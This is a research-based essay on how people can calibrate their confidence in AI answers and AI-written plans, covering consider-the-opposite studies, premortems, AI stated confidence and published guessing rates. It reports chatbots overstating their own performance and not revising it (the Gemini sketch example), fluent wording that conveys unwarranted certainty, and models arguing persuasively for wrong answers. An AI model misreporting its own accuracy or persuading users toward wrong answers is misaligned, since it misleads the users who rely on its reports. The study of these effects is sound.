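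In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 548 students judged an upcoming football game. Explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team also removed the effect of explaining only one result. This seems to contradict Koriat and colleagues' finding that supporting reasons have no effect. The results may differ because the students had just explained one particular outcome, so any second scenario could weaken its influence, whereas the people answering quiz questions had not been steered toward an answer. The football experiment may be the closer comparison for someone who has just read an AI's one-sided explanation.

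Who comes up with the hypotheses may also matter. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study in which Koehler asked some people to generate their own hypotheses before making predictions and gave others a hypothesis to evaluate. Those who generated their own considered more alternatives and were less overconfident. People who see an AI's answer before thinking about the question are in the same position as the second group.

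### When demanding more reasons backfires

Asking people for too many contrary reasons can increase their bias. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, describe a 2002 paper by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, "When debiasing backfires", in which participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas and listed either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. Participants found it easy to think of two, and their hindsight bias fell. Those who had to think of ten found it difficult and concluded that there were few real alternatives, so their hindsight bias increased.

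If a knowledgeable person looks hard for one sound objection to an answer and finds none, the answer is more likely to be right. But almost everyone will struggle to list ten objections, whether the answer is right or wrong. Difficulty finding the ninth and tenth is therefore almost no evidence for the answer, though people can mistake it for support.

An implausible alternative can backfire in the same way. Hirt and colleagues repeated the baseball experiment with basketball and found that people who explained a win by a consistently awful team became surer of the favourite than people who explained only the favourite's win. Considering a ridiculous objection to an AI's answer might likewise make people more confident in the answer.

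The backfire doesn't happen to everyone. Some of Hirt and colleagues' 228 participants named two or eight rivals to the favourite in another contest, either a football championship or an award for the best television comedy. Those low in need for structure, meaning that they were comfortable with ambiguity, gave that favourite a lower chance after naming two rivals than after naming eight. Those high in need for structure gave it a lower chance after naming eight, apparently because they went by the number of rivals and not by how hard it was to name them.

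This experiment also provides rare evidence of transfer. Among people low in need for structure, those who had first named two rivals in another contest gave the basketball favourite a lower chance of winning its division than those who had named eight, even when the other contest was between television comedies. People high in need for structure showed no such difference. Because the experiment compared only two rivals with eight, it is unclear whether naming two made people more cautious or naming eight made them more confident. The experiment also lasted a single session and, like the baseball experiment, measured predictions, not calibration.

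Aiming for one or two specific, plausible reasons therefore seems better than aiming for a long list. An AI can write ten objections in seconds, so its user wouldn't struggle to come up with them, which is what made Sanna and colleagues' participants more certain. The user might instead give the list too much weight because it is long, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Finding the reasons oneself

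When an AI proposes an answer, the user can look for reasons against it herself, ask the same AI for them, or get them from another AI.

Having people look for arguments against an answer themselves has the best support from experiments without AI. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer created a situation similar to an AI user's by giving experts a number as a starting point for an estimate. The number influenced the experts less when they listed arguments against it. In the income-guessing experiment by Ma and colleagues, thinking of the opposite improved calibration without an AI, but the researchers did not then test it with one.

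Thinking about why an answer might be wrong can also improve the answer itself. Herzog and Hertwig had people consider how their first answer to a factual question might be wrong and then answer again. Hills (2025) reports in *Could you be wrong* that combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining two answers given without that step.

Another advantage of the user's own reasons is that they don't come from the AI. If the AI's answer leaves out something she knows about her patient or her company, she may be the only one who can point it out. But people often consult an AI because they know little about the subject, and someone who has never studied contract law will find few useful objections to a legal answer by searching her memory.

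### Asking the AI "could you be wrong?"

Hills proposes asking the AI to question its own answer. He gave ChatGPT-4o several prompts and followed each reply with "Could you be wrong?" In one example, ChatGPT paired the name Sara with words about home and family and the name John with words about careers. Its second reply identified the pairing as a gender stereotype. In another, ChatGPT chose an answer to a medical question about a disorder of a fictional organ, and only its second reply noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

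His third example is the most useful for someone checking facts. Hills asked about the claim that too much choice makes people less satisfied or less likely to choose. ChatGPT explained the effect and gave evidence for it, but left out a review of 50 experiments that had found an average effect of "virtually zero". It mentioned the controversy when Hills asked the follow-up question. Hills ran each example more than ten times with consistent results, and found comparable results with models from three other companies.

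These demonstrations show that a follow-up question can improve a model's answer. They don't show that the user becomes better calibrated, because no users took part. Someone who reads the correction might adjust their confidence sensibly, or might trust the AI too much because it criticised its own answer.

All three examples also began with a flawed answer. A useful test would include correct answers, because an AI can usually find an objection to those too. If the AI says "Yes, I could be wrong" equally often after right and wrong answers, that reply doesn't help the user tell them apart. A specific objection, such as the review of 50 experiments, is more useful because the user can look it up.

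Hills suggests repeating the question until the AI has no more criticisms, but there is some reason to be cautious about long exchanges. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. They found that people who continued beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Those people may have talked longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra conversation misled them.

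### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an AI supplied the opposing case. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first gave their own guess and how likely it was to be right. Half then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone questioned a chatbot freely before giving a final answer and probability. When asked directly, the chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

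The participants knew little about these subjects and were right 55% of the time before they consulted the chatbot. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the chatbot itself, which was right 75% of the time.

People who read both arguments were less ready to follow the chatbot. On average, their probabilities shifted by the equivalent of moving from 50% to about 74% in favour of its answer, compared with about 83% for people who had not read the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, but the difference was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The two-sided arguments therefore seem to have reduced overreliance.

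This experiment gives no sign that two-sided arguments improve calibration. The final Brier score was worse for people who had read both arguments (0.376) than for those who hadn't (0.329). (These scores probably add up the errors on both answers, so someone who always says 50% would score 0.5, rather than the 0.25 they would get if only the error on the chosen answer counted.) Recchia and colleagues point out that the people without the arguments were more confident in the chatbot's answers, most of which were right. But more confidence improves a Brier score only if people were underconfident or if they raise it mainly for right answers, and the paper doesn't establish which was the case. Its other planned measures of calibration showed no difference between the groups.

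People sometimes caught the chatbot's mistakes. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the chatbot had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people either drew contradictory statements out of it or worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles. Looking for contradictions is a reasonable way to test an AI, but it fails when the AI is wrong without contradicting itself.

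#### A persuasive case for a wrong answer

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, GPT-4 gave them an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and a full argument for it. The freelancers then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words on which the choice depended.

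The list of questions did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. For each wrong answer, experts had judged at least one question on the list likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth, though often fewer than half were. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. People who set out to verify a persuasive argument may stop once they find the parts that are true.

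More capable models could make this worse, because an AI that defends whichever answer it has can become more persuasive without being right more often. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which an AI argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so the judges' accuracy fell as the models improved.

### A second AI as devil's advocate

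Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue for the alternative. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists this among the techniques that can reduce overconfidence. A second AI could do the same job for someone working alone.

An advocate that always opposes the first AI will argue for a wrong answer whenever the first AI is right. As with forcing functions, the better the first AI is, the harder it is to do better than simply accepting its answers. Suppose it is right on 80% of two-choice questions, and the user would otherwise accept everything it says. The advocate makes her more accurate only if it changes her mind at more than four times the rate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the rate must be more than nine times as high. The advocate therefore helps only if it is much harder to argue convincingly against a right answer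 than against a wrong one.

Recchia and colleagues describe a test in which Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges instead of people. Hearing both sides made the judges more accurate when the first model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent gain overall. Recchia and colleagues' human participants did not become measurably less accurate when the chatbot was right, so people may handle opposing arguments better than those models did. Neither result shows how hearing opposing arguments affects people's calibration.

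A second AI told to play devil's advocate would disagree with any answer, so its disagreement isn't a sign that the first AI's answer is wrong. If the user wants such a sign, she could ask the second AI the original question without showing it the first one's answer. Agreement would then be some evidence that the answer is right, though weaker evidence if the two AIs tend to make the same mistakes. The devil's advocate is more useful as a source of specific objections that she can check.

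### One answer, with good and poor objections

Suppose a tenant's lease requires 60 days' notice, and her landlord received her letter on 3 March. She asks an AI whether she can leave on 2 May without owing more rent. The AI answers yes and counts the days correctly. It has correctly answered 80% of her similar questions, so she starts with 80% confidence in this answer.

How far an objection should change her confidence depends on how much more often it would come up if the AI were wrong than if it were right. Let r be the chance that it comes up when the answer is right, and w the chance when the answer is wrong:

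New confidence = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2w)

The chances in this table are invented, but they show the difference between good and poor objections:

| What she comes up with | r | w | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AIs make mistakes" | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| "Notice might run from the start of the next month" | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| She checks the lease and finds such a clause | 5% | 50% | 29% |
| She checks the lease and finds no such clause | 95% | 50% | 88% |

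The first objection applies to every answer the AI gives, and her 80% confidence already allows for it. The second is specific to this answer. If notice runs from 1 April, the earliest she can leave is 31 May. Just thinking of this possibility should lower her confidence somewhat, because such worries come to mind more often when something is wrong. She would learn much more by checking the lease. If it has a clause saying this, the AI's answer is probably wrong, although local law might override the clause.

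She would find the clause 14% of the time, so her confidence after checking would still average 80%. But she would be much more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and her expected Brier score would improve from 0.160 to about 0.117. If she had instead taken ten points off for every objection she thought of, she would have been underconfident and learned nothing about the lease.

Her initial confidence in the AI's answer also needs to be sensible. If the AI's neat explanation had made her 95% confident, the same calculation would leave her 66% confident even after she had found the clause.

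## Running a premortem on a plan

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the technique for plans that can go wrong in dozens of places and whose results may not be known for months, unlike an answer about a lease, which can be checked the same day.

### Klein's procedure

Klein described the method in a 2003 book and a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. *The premortem*, an online textbook chapter, gives the steps in the article:

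1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
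5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

*The Pre-Mortem*, a guide that adapts the 2003 version for the US National Weather Service, allows three minutes for writing and about an hour for the whole exercise. The team first deals with the two or three most worrying items and leaves the others for a second meeting. It rereads the list every three or four months to watch for problems that may be starting.

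In a premortem, the leader declares that the plan has been a disaster, and participants have to explain why. Klein argues that people who instead ask what might go wrong still assume the plan will work, so they unconsciously limit what they look for.

The announcement also makes criticism safer, because finding fault is now the task. In one of Klein's cases, a team was developing algorithms for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent member said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. Someone who works alone with an AI can expect less of this benefit, because she has no colleagues to offend.

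None of the five steps includes a probability estimate. Anyone who wants to know whether a premortem improves calibration has to add one before the exercise and another after revising the plan.

### What Mitchell, Russo and Pennington counted

Klein's article cites only one piece of research, *Back to the future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). They varied whether people explained an event as past or future, and whether the event was certain or only possible. Timing made little difference, but people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

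Klein's article describes this as a 30% gain in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But *The premortem* points out that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could be excellent or useless. People who manage serious risks have repeated the mistake. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), written by a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, says that the method increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

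The result suggests that wording a premortem as "the plan has failed" should produce more reasons for failure than "the plan might fail". Setting the scene six months ahead may make the exercise more vivid, but probably matters less than the wording.

### What happens to confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. Confidence in the plan fell most after the premortem, about twice as much as after either kind of list. The students then thought of solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

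A premortem changes people's confidence in a plan twice, and both changes can be reasonable. Confidence may fall when people realise the plan is weaker than they thought, then rise after they improve it. A researcher who measures confidence only after the first change will overstate how cautious people are when they start work.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports one of Veinott's later experiments at Michigan Technological University. In it, 53 students judged a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving people five days to change their email passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or those who did an unrelated task. The difference was large (0.81 standard deviations), but its size is very uncertain because each group had fewer than 20 students.

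A second experiment compared people doing a premortem alone with people doing one in groups. The effect on confidence did not differ measurably, which is encouraging for someone who has only an AI to work with. But the experiment had only 43 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report the largest set of experiments (three preregistered studies and a pilot), with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball playoffs (937 participants), made fantasy football predictions (708), set health goals (615) or solved anagrams (85). After making a prediction or setting a goal, some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagination exercise.

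Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since imagining success may raise confidence. People who did a premortem also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction.

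Gandhi and colleagues call blaming outside causes a self-serving bias. This seems fair for someone who expects the weather to ruin her diet, but luck does decide many basketball games, and a forecaster who remembers this has a good reason to be less confident. Calibration depends on giving each cause of failure about the right probability, whether or not it is within a person's control. Blaming outside causes does more harm when it's time to revise the plan, because people who see nothing they could change will leave it as it is.

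#### When the list gets too long

Klein asks people for every reason they can think of why the plan failed, which carries the risk described earlier for long lists of objections. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Listing twelve thoughts about failure had much the same effect as listing three about success. Someone doing a premortem alone should therefore stop when the reasons become forced. In a team, each person can contribute a few reasons that come easily, and the group still gets a long list.

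### From lower confidence to better calibration

Lowering confidence improves calibration only in people who were overconfident, as planners often are. Keysor and colleagues cite Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who found that people underestimate how long their tasks will take. A premortem is therefore reasonable to try on a typical plan.

Many descriptions of the research claim more than it showed. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* says premortems reduce overconfidence more than other methods do. product-on-purpose's *Premortem* (2026), the documentation for a ready-made premortem that an AI agent can run, says the exercise improves a planner's calibration and cites Veinott and colleagues. But the researchers measured students' confidence in a plan with no known outcome, so nobody can tell whether the students were overconfident at first or whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

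A premortem might also lower people's confidence in a sound plan, because explaining a failure could make it seem likelier, as explaining a Montreal win did for Hirt and Markman's baseball fans. But a plan is itself an explanation of how a project will succeed, so anyone who has just read one may already be inclined to expect success. The premortem might then only cancel the plan's influence, as explaining a rival's win cancelled the effect of explaining Montreal's. The experiments on premortems don't show which happens.

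Improving the plan makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a group's plans succeed 60% of the time and its members are 80% confident in them. A premortem lowers their confidence to 65%, which seems to leave them only 5 points overconfident. But if they also improve the plans enough to succeed 75% of the time, they are underconfident by 10 points.

### Plans with a known outcome

Very few researchers have compared a premortem's findings with what actually happened. The best attempt is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which *The premortem* describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

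The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems nobody had predicted. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified those problems more often. These teams also found more risks that the judges rated as both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, but it comes from about 20 teams and one historical case. It shows that premortems helped people find real risks, but it doesn't show that people knew how likely the project was to fail.

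*Premortem light* (2016) reports a Michigan Tech experiment in which small teams drawn from 48 officer cadets carried out their own plans for six field challenges. The teams used a short premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often, and made fewer errors, without taking more time overall. These results don't show whether the cadets' confidence matched their performance.

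*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) is a longer study of ten teams that did premortems early in a year-long project to develop a game. The teams found an average of 17.8 possible reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs. A team that identifies a serious risk but keeps the same plan should become less confident in it, even if the team has listed solutions.

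EFCOG has the largest record from practice, with 39 premortems at a nuclear site in South Carolina. Teams identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per premortem, in an average of three hours. In projects that later compiled a formal list of risks, 313 of the 425 listed risks (74%) came from premortems. But the premortems took place first, so they had the first chance to find the obvious risks. EFCOG also doesn't report which risks came true, so a long list could mean that the team was thorough or that it worried about many things that never mattered.

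### Questions about an AI's plan

AI assistants often show users a plan before or alongside the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such plans help people notice mistakes. Each of their 214 participants reviewed five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article, for which GPT-4o had prepared a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried through to the draft.

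Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. Before they judged it again, they received one of four treatments:

- The 45 people in the assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. They could pick an AI-written answer or write their own.
- The 50 people in the what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
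- Another 59 people answered both kinds of question.
- The remaining 60 answered neither and just clicked a button.

Everyone then wrote feedback on the work. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. Only these two groups differed significantly, so neither kind of question significantly reduced overreliance compared with no questions.

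Even that one difference is less certain than it looks. The reported figures imply that the test treated 285 pieces of feedback from 95 people as if each came from a different person, which makes chance differences look more significant. Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, but its results contradict their simpler analysis. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and the what-if group the least, but the model reverses the order of all four groups. In the model, feedback also appears more accurate on the faulty plans, although the raw figures show it was less accurate.

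A likely explanation is that someone accidentally set up the statistical model to predict inaccurate feedback. If so, the questions about assumptions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions, a much stronger effect than the paper claims. Otherwise, the two analyses disagree about whether the questions helped or harmed. Either way, the study doesn't yet give a firm reason to prefer one kind of question over another.

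The findings on effort and usefulness are self-reported. Participants found the combined questions more helpful than either kind alone, even though the combination had no measurable advantage. They reported no significant difference in overall mental effort or in how much the questions made them think critically. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions. Participants also rated their confidence in the AI's work, but the study's research questions did not cover calibration.

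#### How close a what-if question comes to a premortem

The what-if question asks what would follow if one step failed, while a premortem assumes that the whole plan has failed and asks for any cause. Someone answering the what-if question can't choose a step that the AI left out, and a missing step was one of the three errors in the experiment. The question also treats failure as only a possibility, and Mitchell and colleagues' results suggest that people give more reasons when they treat it as certain.

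Poor results for what-if questions are therefore weak evidence against premortems. The assumptions questions resemble a premortem in another way, since false assumptions often cause failure. They also gave people specific, AI-written suggestions to consider, while the what-if questions used a fixed template. Either difference could explain why the assumptions group did better.

### Letting an AI write the list of failures

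It takes an AI seconds to list reasons why a plan failed. product-on-purpose acknowledges that all the evidence behind its tool comes from premortems done by people working without AI. The case for an AI-written list therefore depends on the evidence about human premortems.

An AI can suggest risks that a novice has never heard of, and the project manager's presence doesn't stop it from raising them. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card" to a premortem, someone from outside the project with broad experience who will challenge the usual way of doing things. A second AI that didn't write the plan could do part of this job.

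But as with objections to a single answer, the most valuable reasons for failure often depend on knowledge that an AI doesn't have. In another of Klein's cases, a research team learned from a premortem that it would not have time to prepare a business case before a coming corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in the project's 90-minute launch meeting. An AI can't list such a problem unless someone tells it about the review. When an AI criticises a plan it wrote, it is also likely to overlook whatever it missed when writing it.

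Long lists cause a further problem when people turn them into a probability. Suppose an AI lists 20 separate risks and the user gives each a 5% chance of sinking the plan. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the true chance of each is only 1%, it is about 82%. People can hardly tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk by intuition, so a long enough list can make any plan look likely to fail.

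It therefore seems best for the user to write her own list of risks first, then ask an AI what she missed. She should keep only the risks from the AI's list that are specific enough to check or guard against.

### A premortem on an AI-written plan

Suppose a charity manager asks an AI to plan a move to a new donor database. The charity has to send its Christmas appeal from the new database on 1 December, eight weeks away. The AI allows one week for the old supplier to hand over the records, two to remove duplicates, one to import the records, two to test the database and two to train the staff. The plan looks sensible, and the manager writes down a 90% probability that the appeal will go out on time.

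She then imagines that it is 2 December and the appeal has not gone out. She thinks of three causes. The supplier was late, the duplicates took too long, and the only administrator who understood the records fell ill. A second AI suggests twelve more. Most are vague, such as "poor communication", but one is new to her: the company that processes donations has to approve the new system.

For each cause, she estimates the chance that it would sink the plan if none of the causes above it had done so. She then changes the plan. She gets the supplier to promise the records by Friday, removes duplicates only among recent donors, trains a second administrator and applies for approval in the first week. Her estimates for the two versions are invented, but they show the method:

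| Cause of failure | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier hands over the records late | 30% | 5% |
| Removing duplicates takes too long | 20% | 10% |
| The administrator is unavailable | 10% | 5% |
| The payment company doesn't approve in time | 10% | 5% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% |

The chance of success is the chance of avoiding every cause:

Original plan: 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 41%

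Revised plan: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 69%

The 41% shows that her first estimate of 90% was far too high, but it applies to the original plan, which she has since revised. If she kept 41% as her forecast for the revised plan, she would probably be underconfident.

The 69% depends on five guesses, so she compares it with the charity's record. Twelve of its last 20 similar projects, or 60%, finished on time. Her calculation may be too optimistic because it allows only 10% for everything she hasn't thought of, but the record includes projects that nobody examined this carefully, so she settles on 65%.

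She also writes down an early warning sign for each cause, as product-on-purpose recommends. If the records haven't arrived by Friday, she might raise the chance that the supplier makes the plan fail from 5% to 50%. The plan's calculated chance of success would then be about 37%, and she would still have seven weeks to prepare to send the appeal from the old database.

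## Using the AI's stated confidence and other accuracy cues

The charity manager could check her estimate against 20 earlier projects. Someone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject often has no such record and can't think of good objections either, so she needs some outside sign of whether the answer is right. She may have up to four: a probability from the model, how certain its wording sounds, a published accuracy rate, and other models' answers.

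Like Ben in the earlier example, a user who adopts a published rate as her confidence can be well calibrated but won't know which answers to check, because the rate is the same for every answer. A signal can improve her resolution only if it tends to be more favourable for right answers than for wrong ones.

### A probability from the model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues did this in two ways in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they scaled the probabilities of the replies A, B, C and D to add up to 100%. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

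These internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had a resolution of about 0.75 on multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o had 0.78 on short answers, where 0.5 is chance. But chatbots don't usually display these probabilities. A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is, though Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that the confidence it states is less accurate than its internal probabilities.

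*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes experiments by Cash and colleagues in which stated confidence matched performance very poorly. People and four chatbots predicted how well they would do on several tasks, then estimated afterwards how well they had done. Both tended to be overconfident at first. People who did worse than expected lowered their estimates somewhat, but the chatbots did not. In a sketch-recognition game, Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 out of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, then estimated it had identified more than 14. These models are now old, and an estimate of a total score differs from confidence in a single answer, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

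Cash still suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is when the question matters, because low stated confidence is a good reason to distrust the answer. High confidence is worth much less. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and expresses doubt about 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones:

Chance of being right after doubt = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 40%

Chance of being right without doubt = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.14) ≈ 84%

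With this AI, a user should halve her confidence when it expresses doubt, but add only about four points when it doesn't.

### How people interpret the AI's wording

Most users can judge an AI's answer only by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this with 301 participants, who each saw 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The resolution of their estimates, meaning how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, was only about 0.59 to 0.60, far below the 0.75 to 0.78 of the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

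Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers spread the questions roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, although very low-confidence questions were rare in the full multiple-choice collection. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right, and someone who expected them to do better may have had a reasonable idea of their usual performance. The poor resolution is more convincing evidence of a problem, since a broad mix of easy and hard questions should make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

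In the second experiment, the models were prompted to express an answer as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and others gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

The 179 participants understood the wording and were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (resolution was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Length alone can evidently raise people's confidence in an AI's answer, so it is better to ignore length when judging whether the answer is right.

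Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its internal probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already produced an answer may also generate the text that best fits that answer, much as people convince themselves that a choice was right after making it. The experiments didn't test either idea.

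#### Matching the words to the probability

A developer could make a model say "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this using data from their second experiment, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For all three models, participants had lower expected calibration error (ECE) and better resolution in these judgments than people who had read ordinary explanations.

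This is a simulation, and results in real use could be better or worse. The participants had seen confident wording attached to doubtful answers throughout the session, so they had little reason to rely on it. People who found the wording dependable might rely on it more, much as participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to interpret an AI's stated confidence. But people who read "I am not sure" every day may stop noticing it.

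Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who know that an answer is doubtful don't necessarily know a better one. That knowledge helps if they can look the answer up, ask an expert or put off the decision, but the participants could do none of these.

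Participants who thought they knew the subject were no better at judging the AI. With GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for those who rated it lower.

Supporting material, like a long explanation, can make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims on their own, with AI explanations, or with passages retrieved by a search. Those with help were too confident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

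### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a figure that users could easily mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong. Its test asks factual questions on many subjects and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

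The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer. "Guessing rate" is a clearer name. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

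A user who sees a score of 50% might greatly overestimate a model's error rate by assuming that half of its answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The same calculation works for some other models because the firm also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Both Gemini models' scores fit this formula. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on this test, had a net score of 67 and got 79% right, which leaves about 12% wrong.

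| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 13% |

The last column is the relevant one for someone deciding how confident to be in an answer. Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5, but its answers are right more often because it has more knowledge.

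A refusal is a useful signal about a particular question. Argon gave no full answer to half the questions, and nearly all the answers it did give were right. Its users lose many answers they might have had, but they learn which questions to take elsewhere. When a model guesses instead of refusing, users can't tell the guesses from the answers it knows unless its wording reveals them.

None of these percentages applies directly to a user's own work. For the latest version of the test, the firm removed questions that were too easy for models, so models may make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. They may make more in a narrow speciality. The rate also depends on the model's settings. Carbon's rate was 11% at its high reasoning setting and 4% at medium.

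Published rates also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for the model before it. Two months later, its successor guessed 59% of the time. Someone who formed her opinion of OpenAI's models in the summer would have been badly wrong by the autumn, and she might not have noticed that the model had changed. The published figure is only a starting point until she has checked some of the model's answers herself.

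### Agreement among models

Agreement with other models is a signal that varies from answer to answer, but shared mistakes can make it much less informative.

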